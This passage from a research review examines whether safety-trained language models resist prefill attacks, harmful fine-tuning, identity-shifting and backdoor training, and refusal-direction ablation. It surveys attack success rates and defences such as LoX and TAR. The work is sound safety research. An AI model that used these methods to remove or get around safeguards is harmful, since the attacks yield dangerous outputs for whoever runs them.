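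A direct test would be fairly easy to run, because the distilled Llama 8B model and the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B chat model share a pretrained model, and the weights of all three are public. If the distilled model diverged more from the pretrained model than the chat model did late in harmful answers, and also refused less, that would be a clear counterexample to the idea that greater divergence means greater robustness.

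Reasoning can also make models more robust. Li and colleagues placed their imitation reasoning either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's response. The stronger version raised the average attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points with reasoning off and 2.8 with it on when placed in the user's message. It raised the rate by 41.4 points with reasoning off and 34.6 with it on when placed in the model's response. The wording was the same in both places, so the larger effect came from its position relative to the header. In the most extreme case, the success rate on Seed-OSS-36B rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

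The attack was less effective on most models in reasoning mode. For example, it never succeeded on AdvBench requests to GPT-OSS-120B when the model reasoned first, but succeeded on 35.2% when it answered directly. The weights are the same in both modes, so any claim about how robust such a model is or how far it has diverged has to specify the mode.

### Newer models and access to prefilling

In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried 23 prefilling strategies on 50 open models, including the leading ones of early 2026. They used five versions of each strategy and counted a request as answered if any attempt succeeded. By this standard every model was vulnerable, and success rates often exceeded 95%. Larger models were generally no safer.

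The attack's success depended heavily on the prefill's content. Across six recent models, a generic expression of willingness succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests, while the best strategy succeeded on 73.7%. A model that resists one simple prefill may therefore fail against another of about the same length.

Models that resist general attacks can still be vulnerable to tailored ones. The two GPT-OSS models were among the three safest in Li and colleagues' survey, and when Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of the larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, general-purpose prefills succeeded on only 25% of requests. When they adapted the attack to the model's response format, the rate rose to at least 99%. Qwen3-Next Thinking also resisted general strategies better than most models. The most effective general strategy had a success rate of about 32%, but a tailored attack reached 83.8%.

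In many of the successful attacks on other reasoning models, the models wrote the harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. They returned to refusing after a harmful beginning, which meets the usual definition of deep alignment, but only after giving the attacker detailed instructions.

Results varied more among commercial models. Li and colleagues' attack succeeded on 75.8% of AdvBench requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 59.6% to DeepSeek V3.2 through its prefilling feature, but only 3.5% to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude also accepted prefills at the time, so its low rate suggests that the model resists short prefills. However, the attack's prefills were only a few sentences long, and Claude Sonnet 4 had failed mainly on longer ones.

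Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling. In 2025, its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended the feature to developers for controlling the format of answers. Claude 4.6 and later models don't support it, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for software used to build AI agents. Trying to prefill a response from the current Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

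Anthropic also restricts edits to the conversation around a model's recorded reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives a different reason, which is to make it harder for others to train models on Claude's reasoning.

Disabling prefilling protects users of the hosted model but doesn't make the model better at recovering from a harmful prefill. It also prevents outside researchers from using prefills to test recovery, and they already couldn't measure divergence without access to the pretrained model. Open-weight models remain fully exposed to prefilling attacks.

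### Measured and assumed divergence

These failures count against divergence as a measure only if the models that failed had actually diverged a lot. Researchers measured this in only a few cases, mostly in the training experiments:

| Model | Evidence of high late divergence | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat with Qi and colleagues' recovery training | Measured against the pretrained model | GCG succeeded on 18.4% of HEx-PHI requests |
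| Llama-3-8B trained with W-DOOR | Measured against the starting model | Multi-turn attacks succeeded on 44.7% |
| Chat model prompted to state a decision | Measured against the same model without the prompt | A short prefill removed most of the safety |
| Gemma-2-9B with recovery training | Assumed from the training method | Refused only 47% to 61% after 500 harmful tokens |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on 50-token openings | Assumed from the training method | Insertions succeeded on 18% to 34% |
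| Claude Sonnet 4 | Assumed from its reputation for deep alignment | Refused under 25% after 100 harmful tokens |
| Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Assumed from the amount of training | Answered 37% of plain harmful requests |

W-DOOR is the strongest measured case, because multi-turn attacks succeeded against it almost as often as against the starting model, where they succeeded 52.1% of the time. The prompted model is weaker evidence, because its divergence didn't come from safety training.

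The assumption is fairly well supported for the two recovery-trained models, because the same method raised late divergence in the experiment by Qi and colleagues. It has much less support for Claude Sonnet 4 and the distilled model. Even in the measured cases, the researchers calculated divergence on text other than the responses the models were writing when the attacks succeeded. A model could diverge strongly on a standard harmful answer but very little in the situation an attacker creates.

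### Whether the failures show insufficient depth

Supporters of the measure can therefore reply that the models that failed were not aligned deeply enough. The results on longer prefills fit this well. The recovery-trained Gemma model did well at the lengths its training had covered and got gradually worse beyond them. Lyu and colleagues' Llama 2 model, trained on openings of 50 tokens, gave harmful answers to 9.0% of requests at that length and 20.9% at 100. Training on longer openings would probably increase the length at which models fail, although Zhang and colleagues expect attackers to respond with longer prefills.

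The insertion results are harder to explain this way. Insertions of 25 tokens succeeded 18.4% of the time, even though they are shorter than the openings the model had trained on. If supporters reply that the model lacks depth in that context, then depth is no longer a single property of a model that one profile can show. And if they treat every successful attack as proof of insufficient depth, no result could count against the measure.

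To make the reply testable, researchers would have to measure divergence on the attacker's text before running the attack. For example, they could give the same interrupted refusals to the Llama 2 models trained on openings and on insertions, and calculate each model's divergence from the pretrained model just after the harmful text. If the model trained on openings was close to the pretrained model at that point and the other was not, insufficient depth would be a good explanation. If both diverged equally, depth would not explain why insertions succeed on 18% to 34% of requests to the model trained on openings and only 3% to 6% of requests to the model trained on insertions.

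The researchers should also record how likely each model is to return to a refusal, because the pretrained model's chance of doing so may vary with the context. When a refusal is interrupted, the context already contains part of a refusal, so the pretrained model may be more likely to return to one. Training would then need less divergence to make recovery reliable. Lower divergence after an insertion than after a harmful opening could therefore reflect easier recovery rather than shallower alignment.

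Even if the test favoured the insufficient-depth explanation, the measure's practical use would be limited, because developers would need a separate profile for each kind of attack and could calculate one only for attacks they had already thought of.

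## Fine-tuning experiments: whether distance makes safety harder to undo

An attacker who has a model's weights can remove its refusals altogether with a little more training. This might be expected to take more work if safety training has moved the model far from its pretrained version, but experimental results are mixed. In some experiments, models with more safety training lost their safety faster when researchers fine-tuned them on unsafe data, and in others they kept more of it. Hardly any of these experiments measured divergence from the pretrained model, so the amount of safety training usually has to serve as a proxy for distance.

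### How fine-tuning removes refusals

In Qi and colleagues' six-step attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate reached 22.4% after two steps and 76.4% after four. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens of a response, because the aligned model had given the openings of the harmful answers very low probabilities, and training changes predictions most where they are furthest off. The model already predicted the later tokens fairly well, so these predictions changed much less.

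Fine-tuning on harmless data can do some of the same damage. Ten steps on Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, raised the attack success rate to 22.1%, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%. With a set of database queries, the rate was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end of training. Qi and colleagues suspect that the opening tokens are again responsible. Chat models are very likely to begin a helpful answer with words such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in these datasets have no such opening. Training a model to leave it out takes large updates to its predictions for the opening tokens, which may also disrupt the refusals that begin there.

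To test how much the opening matters, they designed a fine-tuning method that resists change at chosen positions. It multiplies the usual update for each token by

weight = 2σ(−β · rise)

where "rise" is how far fine-tuning has lifted the token's log-probability above its value in the aligned model, and β sets the strength of the constraint. The weight starts at 1. Once the log-probability has risen by 2 nats, the weight is down to 0.04 if β is 2, but still 0.90 if β is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so that only the first five tokens had much protection.

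They tried this on three attacks and three harmless tasks. Besides the harmful examples, the attacks were identity shifting, which trains the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent, and a backdoor, which teaches it to give harmful answers when a request contains a secret phrase. They also ran ordinary fine-tuning on their recovery-trained model. The attack success rates afterwards were:

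| Fine-tuning data | Chat model, ordinary fine-tuning | Chat model, constrained fine-tuning | Recovery-trained model, ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 55.2% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 8.1% | 53.9% |
| Backdoor, with the secret phrase | 90.9% | 10.9% | 80.0% |
| Dialogue summaries (Samsum) | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
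| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 0.9% |

Protecting five tokens preserved most of the model's safety. The harmful examples succeeded 86.2% of the time with the weak setting at every position, and 0.5% of the time with the strong setting at every position. But with the strong setting everywhere, the model could no longer learn the mathematics task. It scored 2.1%, compared with 37.4% for the five-token version and 41.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.

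This is good evidence that safety in this model depends on the opening. The constraint works by keeping the fine-tuned model close to the aligned one, so the result isn't evidence that distance from the pretrained model helps. The constraint protects a model only if its owner controls the fine-tuning, as when a company lets customers train its model through an online service, because an attacker with the weights would fine-tune without the constraint.

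The recovery-trained model is more relevant because Qi and colleagues had found that it diverged more from the pretrained model at later tokens than the original did. It kept nearly all its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data. When fine-tuned on harmful data, it did somewhat better than the original but still gave harmful answers more than half the time.

Some of the recovery-trained model's advantage on harmless data comes from how the researchers fine-tuned the original model. When they raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, the original model's attack success rate after fine-tuning on Samsum was only 3.8%, compared with 0.6% for the recovery-trained model. Most of the damage to the original model had therefore come from abrupt early updates that a more careful user would avoid. The gradual start made little difference with the harmful examples, where the rate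 was 89.4% for the original model and 51.5% for the recovery-trained one.

The recovery-trained model's advantage, like its resistance to sampling attacks, may come partly from extra practice at refusing rather than from greater depth. These tests also used plain requests, which a model may still refuse after losing its ability to recover. Zhang and colleagues' recovery-trained Gemma model largely lost that ability after just 50 training steps on harmless instructions.

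### The elasticity account

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that distance from the pretrained model makes safety easier to undo. They describe language models as elastic, meaning that a pretrained model resists being moved and tends to return once safety training has moved it. They call this return "rebound" and claim that a more strongly aligned model rebounds faster.

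Their theory treats a language model as a text compressor. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so the compression rate on a dataset shows how well the model fits it. They consider a model trained on a large dataset, such as pretraining text, and a small one, such as safety examples, and calculate how the fit to each changes when they add a little data of a third kind. Under their assumptions, the fit to each dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data were a million times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen about a million times faster.

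They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force passes through both, and the stiffer spring stretches less. In the model, the size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness:

force ∝ (size of the dataset) × (change in the divergence between the model and the dataset)

The divergence in this formula is between a model and a dataset, not between an aligned model and its base.

The theorem explains why a small amount of new data might do much more harm to safety than to general ability. It gives weaker support to the claim about faster rebound. Taken literally, the formula implies that a larger safety dataset acts like a stiffer spring, so the same disturbance should do less damage to safety. The rebound claim relies instead on a spring pulling back harder the further it is stretched. The theorem also assumes that the model learns all three datasets together, whereas an attacker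 fine-tunes a model that has already finished safety training.

The case for rebound therefore rests mainly on the experiments. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe answers, then fine-tuned each version on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The versions trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster under a small amount of unsafe data, and they ended up less safe than the others. In every case the decline slowed after the initial drop. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

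Rebound also grew with model size and the amount of pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones had a steeper initial drop. The drop was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more tokens, over a range of 2 to 3 trillion.

A steeper drop alone wouldn't be surprising. If unsafe training takes every model to a safety score of 60, a model that starts at 95 falls further than one that starts at 80 and will seem to fall faster, even though it is never less safe than the other. The stronger finding is that the models with more safety training finished lower, because a higher starting score can't account for that.

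However, Ji and colleagues varied only the amount of safety data and didn't measure how far each model had moved from its pretrained version. A model trained on 10,000 examples has probably moved further than one trained on 1,000, but it may also differ in other ways, such as how uniform its refusals are. They measured safety by the average score from a separate model that rates harm, not by attack success rate. An average can fall because a few answers become much worse or because many become slightly worse.

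A second experiment tested whether pretrained models resist alignment. The researchers saved three checkpoints during ordinary fine-tuning, collected each one's answers to new prompts, and trained the checkpoints on one another's answers. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so if earlier checkpoints write simpler answers, moving back towards them would look easier even without elasticity.

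### More safety data and larger weight changes

The results in *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mostly support the opposite conclusion. The researchers used DPO to align copies of the pretrained Llama-2-7B model with 22,500 to 65,600 preference examples. Each model then refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems raised the attack success rate to 33% for the model trained on the least safety data, but only to 15% for the model trained on the most.

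The size of this gap is uncertain, because the paper gives different figures in different places. Its appendix puts the first model at 53%, and a later comparison of the same two amounts of data gives 47% and 11%. The larger dataset has a clear advantage in each version. But the benefit didn't extend to every model and every kind of fine-tuning:

| Model and later fine-tuning | Attack success, 22,500 safety examples | Attack success, 65,600 safety examples |
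|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, mathematics | 47% | 11% |
| Llama 2, general instructions (Alpaca) | 69% | 32% |
| Llama 2, identity shifting | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| Mistral, mathematics | 12% | 22% |
| Mistral, general instructions (Alpaca) | 80% | 69% |
| Mistral, identity shifting | 48.3% | 36.6% |

More safety data helped in four of the six comparisons. The identity-shifting figures are the least reliable because they average three runs that sometimes gave very different results, such as 68%, 0% and 42% on Mistral with the larger dataset.

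Perin and colleagues also subtracted the pretrained weights from the aligned weights to find which parts of the change mattered. They used singular value decomposition to split the change in each weight matrix into separate directions ordered by strength. Keeping only the strongest three to six directions in each matrix was enough to restore the aligned model's safety before any fine-tuning.

They then measured how much of a model's total weight change lay in the ten strongest safety directions. In the model with the least safety data, this share fell from 43% to 17% after the mathematics training. It fell less, from 39% to 22%, in the model with the most safety data, which also lost less of its safety.

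The safety part's share of the total change can fall even as the model moves further from its pretrained weights, because fine-tuning also adds changes in other directions. If the safety part stayed the same size, a fall from 43% to 17% would mean that the model was about two and a half times as far from those weights as before. A model can therefore become less safe as it moves further away.

Their defence, low-rank extrapolation (LoX), makes the strongest part of the safety change bigger:

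new weights = aligned weights + α · (safety change in the k strongest directions)

With α at 1.25, the change in those directions becomes 2.25 times its original size. No further training is involved. Perin and colleagues applied this to the Llama model with the most safety data, using six directions, and then fine-tuned it:

| Later fine-tuning | Attack success without LoX | Attack success with LoX |
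|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% |
| Identity shifting | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

This is the clearest case in which moving a model further from its base made its safety last longer. But the direction of the move mattered more than its length. Extending the whole weight change moves the model further than extending only its strongest directions, yet extending just 6 or 100 directions gave the best result for each of the three kinds of fine-tuning compared. Extending the whole change by a factor of 2.25 also made the model write nonsense, while the six-direction version stayed coherent.

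Even that version was less helpful before fine-tuning. Its helpfulness score fell from 2.08 to 1.79 out of 5, and it answered some harmful requests with just "No". LoX also did not help in every case. On the Llama model with the least safety data, it raised the success rate of identity shifting from 69.3% to 81.3%. It gave no protection when the researchers fine-tuned on mathematics with a higher learning rate.

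Perin and colleagues explain the gains by mapping the attack success rate around each model in weight space. The aligned model sat in a narrow safe region, where a small change to its weights could make it unsafe, and LoX moved it to a wider one. This fits the curvature analysis by Springer and colleagues, in which how difficult an attack is depends on the region around the aligned model. Djuhera and colleagues also found the direction of safety training useful for repairing a Llama 2 chat model damaged by fine-tuning on telecommunications data. In selected layers, they kept only the part of the fine-tuning update that lay along the difference between the pretrained and aligned weights. Unsafe answers on DirectHarm fell from 36.7% to 10.2%.

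### Rebound, variety and traces of earlier training

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested rebound again in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* and asked what determines its speed. They taught pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to follow instructions, then trained them on safe answers for varying numbers of steps, and finally on unsafe answers. Safety fell rapidly to its starting level no matter how long the safety training had lasted.

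Rebound also happened in reverse. When the researchers trained models on bad advice until they gave misaligned answers more widely, a few training steps on good advice restored their earlier behaviour. Rebound therefore seems to affect any behaviour added by a fairly short period of fine-tuning, not just behaviour added by safety training.

Their theory splits each change in safety into two parts. One is the pull of the new training data, which they call the driving force. The other, the rebound force, depends on the model's current behaviour. In the simplest case, where a response is a single token and training on one response doesn't affect any other, the change in the probability p of a safe response is proportional to

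p(1 − p) · [ driving force − p · N_safe + (1 − p) · N_unsafe ]

N_safe measures how narrow the model's range of safe responses is. It is the sum of the squares of each safe response's probability among all the safe ones. N_safe is 1 for a model with only one refusal and 0.1 for a model that uses ten refusals equally often. N_unsafe is the same quantity for unsafe responses. If the model is safe 90% of the time and its unsafe responses vary widely, the rebound force is about ten times stronger with one refusal than with ten.

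The formula also complicates the claim that safer models rebound faster. A model that is safe 99% of the time changes slowly at first because of the factor p(1 − p). If N_safe is fixed and N_unsafe is close to zero, the rebound part of the change is largest when the model is safe two thirds of the time.

To test the effect of narrowness, Huang and colleagues made four sets of safe answers to the same harmful requests. The first used only the sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The second used ten stock refusals, the third used natural refusals from Qwen3-8B, and the fourth rewrote those natural refusals in ten styles, including witty, poetic and technical. Models trained on the narrower sets reached a lower level of safety. When the researchers compared models at equal levels of safety, those trained on the narrower sets also lost it faster during later training, even if that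 training used only harmless instructions.

This result matters for divergence because narrow refusals can increase it. Suppose the pretrained model refuses 1% of the time, using many different wordings. A model trained to refuse every time with the same mixture of wordings diverges by ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 nats per response. A model trained to always refuse with one sentence that the pretrained model would write 0.01% of the time diverges by 9.2 nats. The second model is further from the pretrained model but, according to Huang and colleagues' theory, easier to change back. Their four models may not follow this pattern, since a poetic refusal is also unlikely under the pretrained model. They didn't measure divergence, but doing so would be a good test of whether it predicts durability.

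A further experiment examined what remains of safety training after unsafe training reverses the gain in safety score. The researchers took models with different amounts of safety training and trained each on unsafe data until its safety score was within half a percentage point of the starting level. They then repeated the safety training, and the models that had originally received more of it became safe again faster. They call this the rehearsal priming effect.

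The models' probabilities already differed before the retraining began. On Gemma-2-2B, the log-probability of the original safe answers was still 0.22 to 0.24 nats per token above its starting value in models that had received 128 steps of safety training, and 0.33 to 0.34 nats above it in those that had received 1,024. These models were no safer than at the start, but their output probabilities had not fully returned to their starting values. Some divergence can therefore remain after the safe behaviour is gone. The elasticity account doesn't predict this difference, but it is compatible with it if the models return only partway to the pretrained distribution.

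The leftover trace helped a developer restore safety, but it didn't stop the unsafe training from removing that safety in the first place. The same effect could also work against safety, because a model that has apparently lost a misaligned behaviour can relearn it in a few steps.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure the two forces in a full-sized language model. Their experiments check only whether behaviour changes as the theory predicts. They also cover only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, so the findings may not apply to models that have gone through a developer's full sequence of safety training.

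### How far the results can be reconciled

None of these experiments contradicts another directly, because they differ in almost every important respect:

| Study | Safety training | Later fine-tuning | Measure of safety | Effect of more safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Supervised, 1,000 to 10,000 examples | Unsafe answers | Average harm score | Faster fall, lower final safety |
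| Huang and colleagues | Supervised, varying number of steps | Unsafe answers | Share of safe answers | Rapid return to the starting level in every case |
| Perin and colleagues | DPO, 22,500 to 65,600 examples | Mostly harmless data | Attack success rate | Usually more safety left |
| Qi and colleagues | Full chat training, plus recovery examples | Harmful and harmless data | Attack success rate | More safety left, especially on harmless data |

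Differences in the later fine-tuning data probably explain much of the disagreement. Training on unsafe answers directly weakens refusal until the model complies, whereas harmless data damages safety only as a side effect, so a model with a larger safety margin may stay safe after training on it. This fits Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained model, which was almost unaffected by harmless data but failed more than half the time after training on harmful examples. It also fits Perin and colleagues' Llama results, where more safety data helped preserve safety after training on mathematics and general instructions but not after identity shifting. Their Mistral results don't fit, because more safety data made that model less safe after the mathematics training.

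The method of safety training may also matter. Supervised fine-tuning only makes safe answers more likely, while DPO also makes specific unsafe ones less likely. A larger preference dataset could therefore suppress a wider range of harmful answers. But variety can't be the whole explanation, because Ji and colleagues also increased their safety data by adding new examples, and their models became less durable.

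The conclusion also depends on which outcome is measured. Ji and colleagues emphasise how quickly safety falls, while Perin and colleagues report how much is left at the end. Someone deciding whether to release a model's weights would also want to know how much data and training an attacker needs to reach a given level of harm. None of the four studies compares models with different amounts of safety training on that measure.

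A direct test would compare models that refuse equally often but diverge by different amounts from the same pretrained model. Researchers could fine-tune each one on the same unsafe data, using the best learning rate for each, and count the steps until half of harmful requests succeed. Choosing the learning rate separately matters because a gradual start changed Qi and colleagues' result on Samsum from 23.4% to 3.8% with the same model and data.

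### Testing resistance directly

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) come closest to this standard in *TAMPERBENCH*. They attacked 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways and scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific and convincing help. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. This limit excludes models that comply but are too damaged to be useful. Without it, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's knowledge score from 59% to 18%.

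Every model scored above 0.74 under its most effective attack. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defence, worst-case scores were all between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful requests phrased as jailbreaks. In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no more resistant. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83.

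The benchmark includes several pretrained models alongside their post-trained versions, which allows a rough test of whether divergence makes models harder to corrupt. If it does, the post-trained version, which has diverged from the pretrained model, should score lower than the pretrained model after an attack.

In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained versions usually scored lower than the pretrained ones. The post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the pretrained version, and its worst-case score was 0.85, compared with 0.89. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained versions usually scored higher, although the difference was very small except in the 1-billion-parameter model.

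The scores combine willingness to help with the quality of the help, which makes both results harder to interpret. After the attacks, the pretrained and post-trained Llama models refused about equally often, but the post-trained ones gave better answers to harmful requests because instruction training had made them more capable assistants. In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained models both refused more and gave worse harmful answers. The pretrained Qwen3 models may already have had some safety training, however, which weakens that comparison. Huang and colleagues left the pretrained Qwen3-8B out of their safety tests on the grounds that its released version already includes safety alignment.

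Hossain and colleagues also tested models with defences meant to withstand fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, had developed one of the best known, called TAR. It trains a model against simulated attackers. In each round, a copy of the model goes through up to 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning. The method measures how unsafe the copy has become, then adjusts the original model so that the next attack will do less damage. The quantity it minimises is

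λ₁ · average over simulated attacks of (safety loss after the attack) + λ₂ · (loss of general ability)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. Divergence from the pretrained model doesn't appear in this formula. TAR trains directly for safety after an attack, which is the property that divergence is supposed to indicate.

The gains for refusal were modest. In Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests, jailbreak prompts succeeded on 63.9% of requests after fine-tuning attacks, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct model. A score for conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. With representation rerouting, which pushes the model's activations on harmful requests away from their original values, the jailbreak success rate was 84.8%, worse than with no extra defence. Moving the activations a long way evidently didn't make the change hard to reverse.

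TAR worked better at keeping a model from answering questions about dangerous subjects. Before any attack, TAR and an earlier method, RMU, gave similar accuracy on biosecurity questions, at 28.1% and 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. After fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, average accuracy was 35.2% with TAR and 64.9% with RMU. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

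In an early design, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. The loss rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then quickly fell again, so in a short test the model would have seemed more robust than it was. For the biosecurity experiments, they instead trained the model to make its predictions on dangerous material as uncertain as possible, which held the attacker back throughout the simulated attack.

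TAR held up less well in Hossain and colleagues' wider search. TAR lowered the worst-case score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but even before the attack the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. Most made little difference to the average score under malicious attacks, and those that lowered it more on the Llama models also destroyed much of those models' general knowledge.

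Some defences helped against a weaker attacker. When the researchers limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, a defence called Booster cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, no version of Booster or TAR that they tried brought any of the three models below 0.82. A defence can therefore make an attack harder without preventing it. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

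The worst-case scores are too similar for divergence to predict much about them. Even a perfect measure of robustness would have little variation to explain if every undefended model of a given size ends up between 0.86 and 0.90. The number of fine-tuning steps or harmful examples needed to reach a fixed score would probably vary more. Most of the models in the benchmark have public pretrained versions, so researchers could calculate their late divergence and check whether it predicts these numbers within each model family.

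## Evidence from weights and activations

Models with the same outputs can differ greatly in how easily fine-tuning changes them, so researchers have looked inside models to see what safety training does. The earliest studies found small changes that were easy to remove. Later studies found that the changes are more spread out, but did not find that they are harder to undo. Some researchers now also use internal signals to predict robustness, as others use divergence.

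### Early evidence of small changes

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose abilities they could specify exactly. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count letters in a string, nearly always "a", and then fine-tuned it to count "b". Every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count "a" and damaged the new skill. The researchers call this kind of small addition a wrapper because it changes how the model uses an old ability without removing it.

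They also took models that write short children's stories and trained them to stop including plot twists. In one version, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as for a control model pretrained without such stories. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the first model's stories had twists, compared with 31% of the control's. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps. Although the two models started with the same behaviour, the first still had the old ability and returned to using it faster. The samples were probably small, as nearly every percentage in these results is a multiple of one sixteenth.

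Neither experiment involved safety training. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied that directly, mainly in a small model trained on artificial instructions and partly in Llama 2 and Llama 3. If W is a weight matrix before safety training and ΔW is the change that training makes, an input with activations a produces

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

In the artificial model, the added term ΔWa was close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. It also pointed mostly in directions that W hardly used, which moved the activations for unsafe inputs into a separate cluster. The Llama chat models had similar clusters in their deeper layers.

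Sun and colleagues interpret high divergence on harmful requests and low divergence on harmless ones as deep alignment. However, a small change that acts only when a request looks unsafe could produce the same pattern.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found an even simpler way to switch refusal off, which they describe in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged a chat model's activations over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference. If r is that difference scaled to length one, they could remove it from any activation h by replacing h with

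h − (r · h) r

Removing this refusal direction from 13 open chat models stopped them from refusing harmful requests, with little loss of general ability. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Neither step needed further training.

Wei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about weights in the same year. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) reports that they undid a model's safety alignment by pruning about 3% of its parameters. Together these results made safety training look like a small, easily located component that anyone with the weights could remove.

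### What later studies revised

Yang, Sondej and colleagues found that a small change in the weights can be spread across many neurons. Earlier work had suggested that DPO makes models less toxic by reducing the activations of a few neurons that promote toxic words. Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this by setting those neurons in four pretrained models to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced at most 24% of the fall in toxicity, and less than 4% in two of the models. The rest came from slight shifts across all the neurons in the same type of layer. About half of the neurons moved the model away from toxic language and the other half towards it, with a modest net effect.

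The weights had barely changed. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, and these vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99 before and after training, where 1 means an identical direction. The experiment studied toxic language rather than refusal, so it doesn't directly contradict the pruning result. It is also compatible with a single refusal direction, since a direction in activation space combines the activity of many neurons.

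Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, challenged the idea that safety has its own directions in the weights. They compared base and aligned versions of five Llama and Qwen models to find the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. This preserved more of the gain in mathematics than keeping the part in random directions, but it also preserved more of the harmfulness.

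They also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, this time removing the part of the update that lay in the safety directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability. The strongest directions therefore seem to affect behaviour in general rather than safety in particular. This may help explain why Perin and colleagues' extrapolation along such directions also made their model less helpful. It also means the size of a weight change in these directions is no better than output divergence at showing whether the change is about safety.

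Ponkshe and colleagues found no distinct safety region in the activations either. Activations for harmful prompts from two datasets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those for mathematics prompts. However, their overlap measure compares the subspaces that activations occupy, and two groups can share a subspace and still be easy to tell apart. For example, if one group clusters around +5 on a line and the other around −5, they overlap completely by this measure because both occupy the same one-dimensional subspace, but a threshold at zero separates them. The finding counts against defences that try to isolate a safety subspace, but it doesn't rule out a refusal direction.

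Two more studies complicate the idea of a fixed refusal direction. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) finds that refusal develops across several layers and tokens, which a direction measured only at the end can miss. When an attack such as GCG suppresses the final refusal signal, an earlier part of the pattern often survives, and the paper uses it to detect jailbreaks. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with written reasoning, and a preference method called ORPO on three models. They found that how a model computes refusal depends on the training method as well as the safety data. An internal measure developed on models trained one way may therefore not work on models trained another way.

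### Recognising harm and acting on it

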